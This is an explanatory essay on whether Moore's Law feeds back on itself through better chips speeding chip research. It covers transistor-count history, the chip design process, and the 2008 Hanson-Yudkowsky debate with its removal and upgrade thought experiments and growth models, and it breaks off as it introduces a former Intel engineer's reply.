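# Is Moore's Law recursive? Whether better chips speed up chip research, and the thought experiments used to test it

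## The question and the background it needs

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors, the tiny electrical switches from which engineers build memory and logic. Moore's Law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who described the trend in 1965 and later co-founded the chip maker Intel. The doubling has gone on for about half a century, and the largest products now hold hundreds of billions of transistors in one package.

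Chip engineers do much of their work on computers that contain earlier chips. They write a design as code, simulate it to find mistakes and use software to arrange the transistors. The industry therefore has at least the outline of a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes an input to its own further production. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2021) calls chip progress "a self-reinforcing dynamical process", because cheaper computers made it cheaper to do the modelling and engineering for the next chips.

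*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) estimates that microprocessor performance rose about a thousandfold in the twenty years before 2005. Engineers had the benefit of those faster machines, yet transistor counts kept doubling at much the same rate. If better chips speed up the work on better chips, one might expect each doubling to come sooner than the one before. This effect may be weak, or it may be strong but offset by problems that became harder about as fast as the tools improved.

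### What Moore's Law measures

Moore's original claim was about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components per chip would make each component cheapest. Extra components share the cost of the same silicon and package, but a larger circuit is more likely to have a defect that ruins it, so the cost per component first falls and then rises. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason it would not keep doing so for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, notes that Moore's evidence was a graph with five points.

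Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source. Since 1959 the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface. Moore thought this last source was nearly exhausted, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. He was right about the new rate, though partly by luck. According to Mollick, Moore's reasoning relied on a type of memory chip that turned out to be a failure, and the slowdown came almost at once.

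Many people also know Moore's Law as a doubling every eighteen months, but that figure has a different origin. From the mid-1970s, manufacturers released a new generation of DRAM, the standard memory chip, about every three years, and each generation stored four times as much as the last. Flamm traces the eighteen-month figure to this cycle, since quadrupling every three years means doubling every eighteen months. Over time, people also applied the name to quantities that Moore had not plotted. Four of these need to be distinguished because they have not changed at the same rate.

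The transistor count has the best record. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years.

Density, the number of transistors in a given area of silicon, has grown more slowly lately. It depends on the manufacturing process, and the industry calls each new generation of process a node. Each node nominally shrinks the smallest printable feature by 30 percent in each direction, which halves the area a transistor needs. According to Flamm, new nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years from then until 2014, after which the gap at Intel grew towards five years. Zhang puts the current doubling time for density at more than three years and argues that the transistor count overstates the industry's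 progress, because manufacturers have also made chips larger and put several pieces of silicon into one package. One current AMD product reaches 320 billion transistors by using twelve logic dies, which are separate pieces of silicon.

Speed stopped keeping pace with both of these earlier. Flamm compared the scores of Intel desktop processors on standard test programs. On the tests that use whole-number arithmetic, performance rose by about 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, doubling every year and a half. It rose by about 33 percent a year from late 2000 to 2004, and by about 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, a rate at which doubling takes more than four years. Heat was the main reason for the slowdown. Around 2003–4 manufacturers found that they could no longer raise the clock rate, the number of ticks per second that time a processor's work, without expensive cooling. They instead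 used the additional transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, which helps only with work that programmers can divide among the cores.

The price of computation is what a user pays for a given amount of calculation. Flamm calculates that, with silicon processing costs roughly constant per unit of area, a new node every three years cuts the cost of a transistor by 21 percent a year, and a new node every two years cuts it by almost 30 percent. He finds that these declines slowed considerably after about 2012. The recent trend looks better for the chips that run AI systems. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that their performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. But this trend covers only three years and was uneven. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the price barely fell until mid-2024, then fell quickly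 as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

Strictly, Moore's Law concerns only the number of transistors on a chip. This matters for the feedback loop because chip research produces more and smaller transistors, but engineers doing that research benefit from faster computers, or from more calculation for the same money. Since about 2004, additional transistors have increased speed less than they used to.

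### How a new chip comes about

Engineers design, simulate and check chips with software called electronic design automation (EDA). *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) follows a chip through thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. Six steps cover the essentials.

1. In the architecture step, engineers decide what the chip is for, set targets for its performance, power use and area, and divide it into blocks. They simulate different arrangements of the blocks to see which performs best.
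2. Circuit design begins as code that specifies what every block does on each tick of the clock. Software later translates the code into a network of logic gates, gives every gate a place on the silicon and routes the wires between them.
3. Verification is the search for errors before anyone manufactures anything. Engineers run the code through enormous numbers of simulated situations, and for some parts they prove mathematically that a fault cannot occur. This step can take up to 70 percent of the effort in a project, depending on the design.
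4. At tape-out the design team hands the finished layout to the factory as a file. The file determines the masks, the patterned plates through which light prints the circuit onto silicon. One set of masks for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars.
5. Fabrication takes three to four months. The wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips, go through thousands of processing steps.
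6. Testing starts when the first real chips come back. The first version rarely goes into production. Engineers find faults, correct the design and order new masks, and each such round adds months.

In practice the steps overlap, and engineers often go back to an earlier step because of a problem in a later one. Chip design ends at tape-out, before manufacture begins, and consists of choosing the circuits, laying them out, and checking both the circuits and the layout.

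Making transistors smaller is a separate job, called process development, in which other engineers learn how to manufacture smaller or better transistors reliably. They work on light sources, materials, machinery and cleanliness. They also use computer models, but they have their own schedule. For some years Intel made this separation explicit in a scheme it called "tick-tock". Every two years it moved an existing processor design to a new process (a "tick"), and the year after, it introduced a new design on that process (a "tock"). The intervals between nodes also depended on agreement across the industry. Flamm links the change from three years to two in the 1990s to a joint road map that coordinated the technologies a new node requires, so that they would be ready at the same time.

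A faster computer could therefore help a design team a great deal without making the next manufacturing process arrive any sooner. Moore's 1975 figures suggest a similar division between design and manufacturing. Larger chips and finer lines come from better manufacturing, and he expected the contribution from clever layout to run out.

### The debate of 2008

The question of whether Moore's Law feeds on itself came up in an argument about artificial intelligence. In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a prospect nicknamed "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

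Hanson opened on 12 November by observing that people use some tools to improve others, and that when these relations form a circle, the whole set can improve together. He thought that such bursts of improvement contribute to growth but usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His example of a failed burst was Douglas Engelbart's project, proposed in 1962, to use computers to build ever better computer tools. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. His tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson explained this by arguing that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders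 and users.

Yudkowsky blamed the weakness of the loop, arguing that Engelbart's inventions did not speed up his own engineering enough to produce the next round of inventions. Such an explanation needs a way to tell a strong loop from a weak one, and chip making offered a real case with decades of measurements. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, published in December, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed two thought experiments that give Intel's engineers much older or much newer computers. He was replying to Tim Tyler, a commenter who held that Moore's Law was already recursive. Yudkowsky used chips only as an illustration. He called Moore's Law a red herring for forecasting AI and left it to better-qualified people to predict how long the trend would last.

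### Three shapes of growth

In everyday speech, any exponential growth counts as accelerating, but this dispute needs a more precise definition. Yudkowsky began with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The man buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest too. His cumulative earnings now rise by $100,500 a year, which is still a straight line, but slightly steeper. Suppose instead that he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest. His holding then grows by 4 percent a year and doubles about every 18 years, however large it becomes.

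In linear growth, the quantity *s* rises at a constant rate, *ds/dt = k*. In exponential growth, the rate is proportional to the quantity, *ds/dt = ks*. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises faster than the quantity itself, for instance as its square, *ds/dt = ks²*. Yudkowsky's example of hyperbolic growth is an imaginary chip industry whose engineers are software running on its newest chips. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. The second also takes 18 months of the engineers' own time, but they now run twice as fast, so it takes nine calendar months.

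The table gives the months needed for each successive doubling of a quantity that starts at 1 and first doubles in 18 months.

| Growth from | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 to 4 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 to 8 | 72 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 144 | 18 | 2.25 |
| Total | 270 | 72 | 33.75 |

The doubling time shrinks only in the hyperbolic column, and this is the kind of acceleration at issue. The column's entries add up to 36 months in the limit, and at that point the formula gives an infinite value. Yudkowsky did not take that literally, because physics as currently understood rules out infinite computation in finite time, and any real process would leave the curve earlier.

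Transistor counts have grown roughly exponentially for fifty years. The closest thing to an acceleration came in the 1990s, when the time between new manufacturing nodes fell from three years to two, but that happened only once and later reversed.

There could still be a loop. Someone who reinvests interest has one, and it produces only ordinary exponential growth, because the money would have grown linearly without it. Hanson made a related objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, that factors of growth can encourage one another in a circle without any acceleration. Yudkowsky replied that he meant something narrower by "recursion", which is taking the curve that relates progress to time, *y = F(t)*, and replacing time with accumulated progress, *dy/dt = F(y)*. Linear progress then becomes exponential, and exponential progress in chip speed becomes hyperbolic. He added that the new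 curve can even be slower than the old one if returns diminish strongly enough.

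## The case that the loop is weak

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky argued that better computers help chip engineers only a little. He estimated that taking away ten years of progress in computers, or adding ten, would change an eighteen-month doubling time by about one month. He admitted that this figure was a guess, so the argument is interesting largely for its method of telling a weak loop from a strong one.

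### A windfall as a test

In Yudkowsky's parable, an investor can spend the interest on his bonds or reinvest most of it, and his holding grows exponentially only if he reinvests. The investor also suggests several other habits, which Yudkowsky judges by asking what would happen if $10,000 fell out of the sky.

If the man owns one bond and spends everything else, the windfall doesn't raise his later income, because being richer doesn't increase his salary or what his bond pays. The same is true if he buys a $100 bond every year, since he would have bought it anyway. If he invests half of any money he finds, he puts $5,000 into bonds. At 5 percent interest, his income rises by $250 a year, and he can invest part of that too. If he invests only 0.1 percent of everything he earns, the windfall adds $10 in bonds and 50 cents a year in income. Yudkowsky counted this last habit as a real feedback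 loop, but an extremely weak one whose effect any stronger loop would easily exceed.

A loop can therefore fail in two ways. It may stop after one improvement. Yudkowsky's example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. A compiler that makes other programs faster can also make itself faster, but using it on itself again brings no further improvement. The loop may also be sustained but weak, like the investor's 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky used "strong recursion" to mean a loop that avoids both failures, so that each gain in output raises the rate of further gains by a large factor.

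The windfall also gives a general way to test for a loop, by adding to the accumulated stock from outside and watching how the rate of accumulation responds. A growth curve alone cannot show whether there is a loop, since an industry can grow exponentially with or without one. In chip making, the stock is the computing power available to engineers, and the rate is what Yudkowsky called research velocity, or how much research advances per unit of calendar time.

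### The removal test and the upgrade test

In December 2008, Yudkowsky proposed two thought experiments about the computers that Intel's engineers use. In the removal test, he asks how much the next generation of chips would slow down if the engineers could use only the sort of computers available in 1998. In the upgrade test, he asks how much Moore's Law would speed up if they received computers from 2018, in sealed black boxes that pass on none of 2018's knowledge. Without the seals, the engineers could open the machines and copy them, and the test would measure the value of stolen designs.

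Yudkowsky used "Moore's Law" to mean all the exponential trends in computing, including disk space and memory bandwidth, and assumed a doubling every eighteen months. Ten years at that rate is 6.7 doublings, so each test changes the engineers' computing power by a factor of about 100.

He predicted that "not all that much happens" in either test. He expected a doubling to take about nineteen months with the old computers and seventeen with the new ones. Progress that normally takes ten years would take about seven months longer with the old computers and seven months less with the new ones. A hundredfold change in computing power would therefore change the speed of research by roughly 6 percent.

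He also named two answers that he considered far wrong. One is that with 1998 computers, progress would fall to roughly its 1998 rate in transistors added per year. That would nearly halt progress, because chips in 2008 had about 100 times as many transistors as in 1998, on the eighteen-month assumption, so the next doubling would take about two centuries. The other is that with 2018 computers, Moore's Law would run ten times faster, with a doubling every 1.8 months until the engineers reached the 2018 level a year later.

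Many answers lie between these and Yudkowsky's own. If the sealed computers cut the doubling time from eighteen months to nine, for example, the loop would be far stronger than he expected but far weaker than in the answer he rejected. Ruling out the extreme answers therefore does not show that the effect is as small as one month.

Yudkowsky wrote that he did not work at Intel and could not answer the questions, and he invited anyone from the company to explain why the old computers would slow Moore's Law to a crawl. Jed Harris, a former Intel employee, replied that the effect was considerably larger than Yudkowsky thought.

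### Why computing might not be the limit

The prediction rests on the idea of a limiting resource, the input that holds up the others and whose increase would therefore speed research most. If engineers spend most of a project waiting for simulations to finish, computing is the limiting resource and faster machines shorten the project. But if the simulations finish overnight and the engineers then wait three months for a factory to return test chips, a faster machine saves only a few hours.

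Yudkowsky believed that neither the serial speed nor the price of computing was Intel's limiting resource. Serial speed is how fast one processor core finishes steps that must be done one after another. He based this belief on a guess that Intel spent little on computing clusters and supercomputers compared with salaries and factories, and said one would have to ask someone at Intel to find out.

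If the guess is right, low spending is evidence that the loop is weak. A company whose research was held up by a lack of computers could buy more, and if computers were a small part of its budget, doubling their number would be cheap. If it chooses not to, it presumably expects little benefit. But this reasoning applies only to the amount of computing. Intel could not have bought a processor in 2008 with the serial speed of a later generation at any price, so its budget cannot show how much such a processor would have been worth.

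One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern research chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would use many of the old machines together. He thought such a cluster could certainly simulate a design with a hundred million transistors, and that this would not slow the company very much. He expected Intel to spend more on computers, but still only an insignificant fraction of its income. He said that simulating the physics of possible new chip technologies might be a problem.

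Whether this answer holds up depends on the share of its income that Intel spends on computing, a figure he did not have. If the price of computing also returned to its 1998 level, Intel would have to pay about 100 times as much for the same computation. A computing bill of 0.01 percent of income would grow to 1 percent, which a company would hardly notice, but a bill of 1 percent would grow to equal its entire income. The answer also assumes that programmers can divide the work among many machines without losing much speed.

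Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave a more specific reason to think the loop is weak. He strongly believed that the bottleneck was learning to make circuits work reliably at the next smaller size. Once a company can do this, he argued, it can probably gain speed by manufacturing its existing design at the new size. If he is right, process development sets the pace of Moore's Law, and computers that help design more elaborate circuits have little effect on it.

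If neither the speed nor the price of computing limits the research, something else has to explain why the doublings have been so regular. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in a reply to Hanson. He wrote that if the tests had a tremendous effect, the computers would be keeping chip research "rigidly on track", and the loop could plausibly be the main cause of the exponential curve. If the effect was small, one would have to look for other causes. He suggested that buyers respond to computing power logarithmically, meaning that each doubling is worth about the same to them as the last. A chip maker would then spend just enough to deliver the next doubling.

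Yudkowsky (2013) returned to this possibility in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He wrote that Intel may have adjusted the growth of its research spending to meet the industry's expectations, while the underlying problems became harder at an irregular rate. Someone at the company must have made such decisions, so the idea can be tested in principle, but he did not see how to test it with easily obtained data.

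The 2013 paper also proposes its own limiting resource, the time needed for discoveries that each depend on the one before. Yudkowsky called this serial causal depth. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity, and more inventors would not have removed the need to wait. He pointed out that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast. Research and development cost about 17 percent of the company's sales, so doubling it would have been difficult but possible. He inferred that Intel expected its largest future gains to come from discoveries that its researchers could make only after completing the current ones.

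But Intel's decision has other possible explanations. If customers pay about the same for each doubling, as Yudkowsky himself suggested, a second research staff might not earn back its cost even if it produced the next chip sooner. And a process whose steps must happen in order may still speed up if faster computers shorten the steps.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

For comparison, Yudkowsky pointed to the strong loop in his hyperbolic example, an imaginary chip industry whose engineers are uploads, human minds running as software on the industry's own chips. He wrote that "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers."

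Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to an internet mailing list, quoted an early version of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which computer power doubles every two years of the researchers' own time and reaches infinity four years after computers match human researchers. Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. Two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) said the scenario illustrated positive feedback but was not a plausible forecast. He said nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that artificial researchers would have exactly the same abilities as human ones. He defended it as a minimum case because it left out any increase in intelligence.

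The 2008 version starts from an ambiguity in the historical record. Moore's Law may be exponential in calendar time, which Yudkowsky expressed as the number of times Mars has orbited the Sun, or in the time that researchers have spent thinking, experimenting and building. Both descriptions fit the past equally well because human brains run at a constant speed. Yudkowsky preferred the one based on research time because the orbit of Mars does not cause anyone to invent a better transistor. The mathematical argument then has five steps.

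1. With human engineers, chip speed *s* grows exponentially with calendar time *t*, so *s = e^t*. One unit of time is the period in which speed grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. If speed doubles every 18 months, this period is about 26 months.
2. Let *y* be the amount of time that the engineers themselves have experienced, called subjective time. If progress depends on this time, the same curve becomes *s = e^y*.
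3. Engineers who run on chips of speed *s* experience *s* units of subjective time in every unit of calendar time. Therefore *dy/dt = s*.
4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives *dy/dt = e^y*. The more time the engineers have experienced, the faster they accumulate more of it.
5. Dividing both sides by *e^y* and integrating gives *e^(−y) = C − t*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the starting point. Hence *y = −ln(C − t)*, and chip speed is *s = 1/(C − t)*.

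The formula gives an infinite speed when *t* reaches *C*. If the engineers start at human speed, *y* is zero when *t* is zero, so *C* equals 1 and the formula reaches infinity after about 26 months.

Yudkowsky's simpler calculation, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, gives 36 months. The equation gives a shorter total because in it the engineers switch to faster chips continuously, while in the simpler calculation they switch only after each doubling.

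| Chip speed | Engineers' own time (months) | Calendar months, new chips after each doubling | Calendar months, continuous upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 18 | 18 | 13.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 18 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 18 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 to 16 | 18 | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| All further doublings | no limit | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| Total | no limit | 36 | 26 |

To apply the upgrade test to this industry, Yudkowsky supposed that the engineers receive chips from six doublings in the future while their technical knowledge stays the same. Six doublings multiply speed by 64, so the engineers would work 64 times as fast by the calendar, though they would notice only that the planets seemed to move more slowly. A doubling that used to take 18 months would take between eight and nine days. The engineers would need about seven weeks to learn how to make the chips they had received, which is nine years' work at human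 speed, and could then build faster ones. At the real Intel, a slightly larger increase in computing power was supposed to shorten an 18-month doubling by one month.

The comparison shows what a strong loop would look like, but it is not evidence that the real loop is weak. Yudkowsky derived the factor of 64 from his assumptions, and the change from eighteen months to seventeen was a guess about an actual company.

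The derivation also assumes that the ordinary loop is weak. A human engineer's computer becomes about 100 times faster in ten years while the engineer's brain stays the same, so a simulation that once took a week may finish in under two hours. An uploaded engineer speeds up along with the computer, so a week-long simulation still takes a week of the engineer's own time after every upgrade, and simulating designs with more transistors takes longer. If human engineers sustained the eighteen-month doubling only because their tools became faster relative to their thinking, uploads could not sustain it even in their own time. Step 2 therefore holds only if faster tools contributed little to the historical curve.

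### What the model leaves out

Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and listed what one would have to assume:

- The rest of humanity also runs on the chips, so that the market for them and the investment in factories speed up along with the engineers.
- Robotics improves at the same rate and gives the engineers equally fast sensors and manipulators. If it does not, the pace of physical work becomes the limit, and the curve for sensors and manipulators has to replace the curve for chips in the equation.
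- The technology has not yet reached its physical limits.
- A chip that gains more parallel processing still makes an uploaded mind think faster. Yudkowsky justified this by noting that brains do many things in parallel, and he assumed that the hardware had not yet exploited all of that parallelism.

Yudkowsky also named several effects that the model ignores. As computing became cheaper, the industry could copy its researchers or pay to run some of them at twice the speed. Somebody would surely try to make the uploads more intelligent, and the improved uploads could then improve themselves further. He thought this last effect was the important one, and that a model in which minds only get faster missed the difficult part of the subject. He had no explanation of how a whole civilisation would come to live inside its computers.

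The infinite value is less essential to the model than it may seem, because any curve can replace the exponential in step 2. Yudkowsky tried a curve in which chips designed by human engineers stopped improving in 2020, until ten years of research produced a breakthrough in 2030. Uploaded engineers would meet the same obstacle after the same amount of research and would also need ten years of their own time to overcome it. Their chips would not improve during those years, so they would run at a constant speed and growth would no longer be explosive. But little calendar time would pass, because they would already be running fast when the stall began. If they had started at human speed in 2008, they would be 256 times as fast by their own year 2020, and the ten years would take about two weeks, whereas a stall at the very beginning would take the full ten years.

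Yudkowsky added that a system that feeds back into itself in this way could stay stuck for a billion years if its output were flat or bounded. A few days later, in his debate with Hanson, he restated the model more modestly, saying that the hyperbolic curve would last only as long as Moore's Law would have stayed exponential with human engineers.

Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's definition of recursion and objected that the model left out the usual elements of even the simplest standard growth models. In real economies, he wrote, dozens of factors typically develop together and several of them speed each other up, yet the usual result is still exponential growth, with rare jumps to a higher rate. He argued that anyone who picks two factors that plausibly help each other, and ignores diminishing returns and everything else, can produce a model in which growth accelerates to infinity. He added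 that research laboratories such as Intel's trade off their workers' speed against salary and experience, so a model in which only speed matters "misses an awful lot".

In reply, Yudkowsky compared his model with one Hanson had published, in which computers do human work. Both models dealt with situations nobody had observed, and Yudkowsky thought past experience supported Hanson's mathematics no better than his own. But Hanson's objection weakens the case for the imaginary industry more than it weakens Yudkowsky's estimate for the real one. If other factors usually dampen a loop, they should also dampen the gain Intel gets from better computers, which makes a small effect more likely.

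### Would faster engineers break the trend?

Yudkowsky restated the argument in 2013 by recounting a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting the future from exponential trends. Kurzweil had a graph that extended the historical curve of Moore's Law until a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked him whether it made sense to extend the curve past the point where minds with a billion times as much computing power would exist. Kurzweil answered that such minds were exactly what would keep Moore's Law going. He also seemed to suggest that chip making might become harder as fast as the minds got better at it, which would keep the doubling time constant. Yudkowsky dated these views to 2001 and cautioned that Kurzweil had answered off the cuff and may no longer hold them.

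In Kurzweil's answer, the trend comes first and the engineers' ability adjusts to it, but Yudkowsky reversed this order of causes. He assumed an underlying difficulty curve, in which each more advanced chip requires more knowledge and better manufacturing than the last. Human engineers advance along this curve through theories, experiments and tools, and Moore's Law describes how fast they have done so. Faster engineers should therefore produce a faster Moore's Law. The doubling time would stay the same only if chips became harder to make just as faster minds took over the work, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that coincidence.

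Yudkowsky acknowledged an obvious objection to this view. Anyone can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has measured the difficulty curve or the growth of knowledge, and a different choice of unmeasured quantities might give a different forecast. Extending the observable curve may be safer. He associated this position with the "outside view", which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases without relying on its internal details.

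He answered with the extreme example of minds that ran a million times faster than human ones. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. In 20.9 hours, they would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. He asked whether anyone would still expect these minds to need a year and a half to develop their next generation of computers.

This answer rests on a principle from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that a statistical pattern observed under one government policy may break down under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Yudkowsky applied the warning to Moore's Law. Human brains did the research behind every point on the historical curve, so the curve cannot be trusted to predict progress by researchers of another kind.

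The example is convincing about faster engineers, but giving engineers better computers is a different change. Yudkowsky counted processor-design programs among the tools that engineers had built along the way. In a note, he added that Intel's largest Core i7 processors had more than two billion transistors and that engineers could no longer design such chips without computers. The loop could still be weak, because engineers who cannot work without computers may gain little from faster ones if slower machines can do the same work in time.

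## The case that chip progress already feeds on itself

Tim Tyler, the commenter whose view Yudkowsky set out to refute, largely agreed with him about Intel. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Tyler wrote that Intel's chips have only minor direct effects on the company's own productivity. He still held that Moore's Law is recursive, because he thought the loop runs mainly through the rest of the economy. Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, claimed that more computing power inside the company speeds up its progress a great deal, which could be true even if Tyler is wrong about the wider economy, and vice versa.

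### A loop through the whole economy

Tyler said he had not written the sentence that Yudkowsky attributed to him, but would happily defend a similar view. He argued that developments in each generation of technology accumulate and speed up progress towards the next. Faster chips help the programmers who write Intel's software tools and the companies that design the screens, keyboards and other components of the computers Intel uses. They also help people elsewhere put useful material on the internet, where Intel's employees find it. Tyler called Intel's processors "just one organ in the self-improving ecosystem that is human civilisation".

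The removal test would miss most of this, because Intel's engineers could still use knowledge and components that everyone else had produced with newer machines. When Yudkowsky argued that computing was not Intel's limiting resource, Tyler replied that he would not expect it to be, and that this was "the wrong sum". Computers could therefore contribute a lot to chip progress as a whole even if the effect at Intel is small.

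The two men also disagreed about how much human engineers have changed. Both accepted that the genes behind the human brain had hardly changed. But Tyler thought culture educates people and machines extend their abilities, with each generation building on the last, and that Yudkowsky barely acknowledged this. Tyler gave the example of a woman who uses her phone during an IQ test. She photographs the questions, sends them to paid test-solvers in India and finishes within twenty minutes with an absurdly high score.

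Tyler (2013), in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applied this to Yudkowsky's model of engineers running on their own chips. In that model, engineers whose speed never changed produced the past doublings. Tyler argued that people produced them together with their culture, machines, software and networks, and that everything except the people had been improving quickly. He thought even the people had improved in a sense, citing the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, which he attributed to better "cultural software". He also saw progress as a partnership in which the machines' share grows, rather than a period in which humans cause progress followed by one in which machines do.

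In an online discussion of this reply, another reader summarised Tyler as saying that engineers were using better and better computers while Moore's Law held, so the historical curve already includes the gain from better tools, and that there is no reason to expect future progress to rise above that curve. Tyler accepted the summary.

The first half of that argument is sound, and it challenges the assumption in Yudkowsky's model that better tools had contributed little. The second half does not follow. If progress depends on both minds and tools, and only the tools became faster in the past, then making the minds faster too should raise progress above the old trend, unless the speed of the minds was not limiting progress. Tyler's point may make the expected rise much smaller, but it doesn't remove it. One participant repeatedly asked Tyler to change a term in one of the simple growth models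 and show how the outcome changed. Tyler pointed to his other writings and gave no equation.

Another suggestion in that discussion was to check quickly whether people are the limiting resource by seeing whether laboratories run all night while researchers wait idle for results. Where they don't, faster researchers would speed up the work. Tyler answered that engineers built computers to be fast where people are slow, so a computer that mostly waits for its user may still have contributed a lot. He added that Intel would make no progress without its tools. He was right that waiting time does not measure contribution, but his Intel example removes the tools entirely, whereas Yudkowsky's tests replace them with older or newer ones.

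### Why a strong loop might produce only steady growth

Tyler pointed to an earlier statement of this view of chip making in *The Genesis of Purpose*, a 1991 lecture by the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins. By Tyler's account, Dawkins described how computers help design the next generation of computers, called the process "self-feeding co-evolution" and used the term "take off". In biology, co-evolution means that species shape one another's evolution, as predators and prey do. Tyler concluded that self-improvement had been going on for millennia and that it was a mistake to treat it as a future event.

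Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, set out in a 2001 essay, is a similar argument. In his view, each stage of an evolutionary process, including technology, supplies more capable methods for creating the next, so progress speeds up. He went further than Tyler by claiming that the rate of exponential growth itself rises over time. His version is easier to test because it implies that doubling times should shorten. The doubling time of transistor counts has not shortened over the past fifty years, but Kurzweil applied his law to the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, which has a different history.

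Anyone who thinks the loop is strong has to explain why the doublings have not sped up. *The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 essay that argues against an explosive improvement in AI, offers an explanation. Each generation of computers helps design the next, but designing each generation in a given amount of time takes twice as much computing power as designing the last. The engineers' computers improve at the same rate as their task grows, so the time per generation stays the same.

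The essay presents this as one case of a general rule that each doubling of a resource brings roughly the same gain in capability. Chess programs, for example, gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computing power doubles. In the late 1980s the essay's author added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga 500, and about twenty years later he added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell PC. Each upgrade doubled the machine's memory, and the two were about equally useful in practice, even though the second was some 4,000 times larger.

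A simple calculation shows how strong a loop can be without accelerating progress. Suppose chip progress depends only on computing, and a doubling takes eighteen months because the engineers' machines need that long to work out the next design. In the upgrade test, the engineers receive machines about 100 times as powerful, so the first doubling takes between five and six days. The second design needs twice the computing on the same sealed machines, so it takes about eleven days, and the third takes about twenty-two. Ten years' worth of doublings would take about a year and a half, and by then the machines' advantage would be used up. In the removal test, the first doubling would take 150 years.

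These results are close to the answers that Yudkowsky called far wrong, yet the industry they come from would have a record of doubling exactly every eighteen months. *The Curve of Capability* describes a less extreme case, since it treats chip design as only one of the technologies behind Moore's Law.

### What would count against the broad version

Tyler wrote that without a self-improving system we would not see technology advance steadily. But steady growth could also come from chip makers' spending decisions, as Yudkowsky suggested. Tyler could also have explained faster doublings by crediting the loop, or slower ones by saying that the problems were getting harder faster than the tools improved. Unless someone measures the difficulty of the problems separately, the broad version is consistent with any growth curve.

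In an economy-wide removal test, everyone, not only Intel, would have to use computers from ten years earlier. If Tyler's broad version is right, chip progress should then slow down, though perhaps only after several years, because a faster chip takes time to lead to better software and components. If progress continued at the old pace for a decade or more, the broad version would be wrong.

Nothing like this experiment has ever happened. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, points out that the law's first sixty years were unusually favourable to technology. There was no major war in Japan, Taiwan or the United States, and the American government subsidised research because it saw computers as an advantage over the Soviet Union. The essay uses these conditions to question how robust the trend is, but they also mean that no large shock has interrupted the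 economy-wide loop. Even the effect of a war would be hard to interpret, since it would destroy factories and research budgets along with computers.

Comparing industries is more practical. Makers of aircraft, cars and medicines can also buy better software, use the internet and hire better-educated staff. If these shared benefits were the main reason chips improved so fast, other industries that use computers heavily should have improved at a similar rate. No aircraft maker has improved its product a thousandfold in twenty years, as chip makers did with microprocessor performance. The shared benefits may have sped up progress everywhere, but something particular to chips must explain most of the difference. One candidate is that transistors still work when made far smaller, which would be true with or without a feedback loop.

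### What Harris saw at Intel

Harris's claim is narrower and easier to check. He spent two of his years at Intel in process engineering, where he ran the company's AI lab. Replying to Yudkowsky's invitation to anyone from Intel, he wrote that more computing power leads to faster progress, that the relationship is probably close to linear, and that "the multiplier is not small". He gave two examples.

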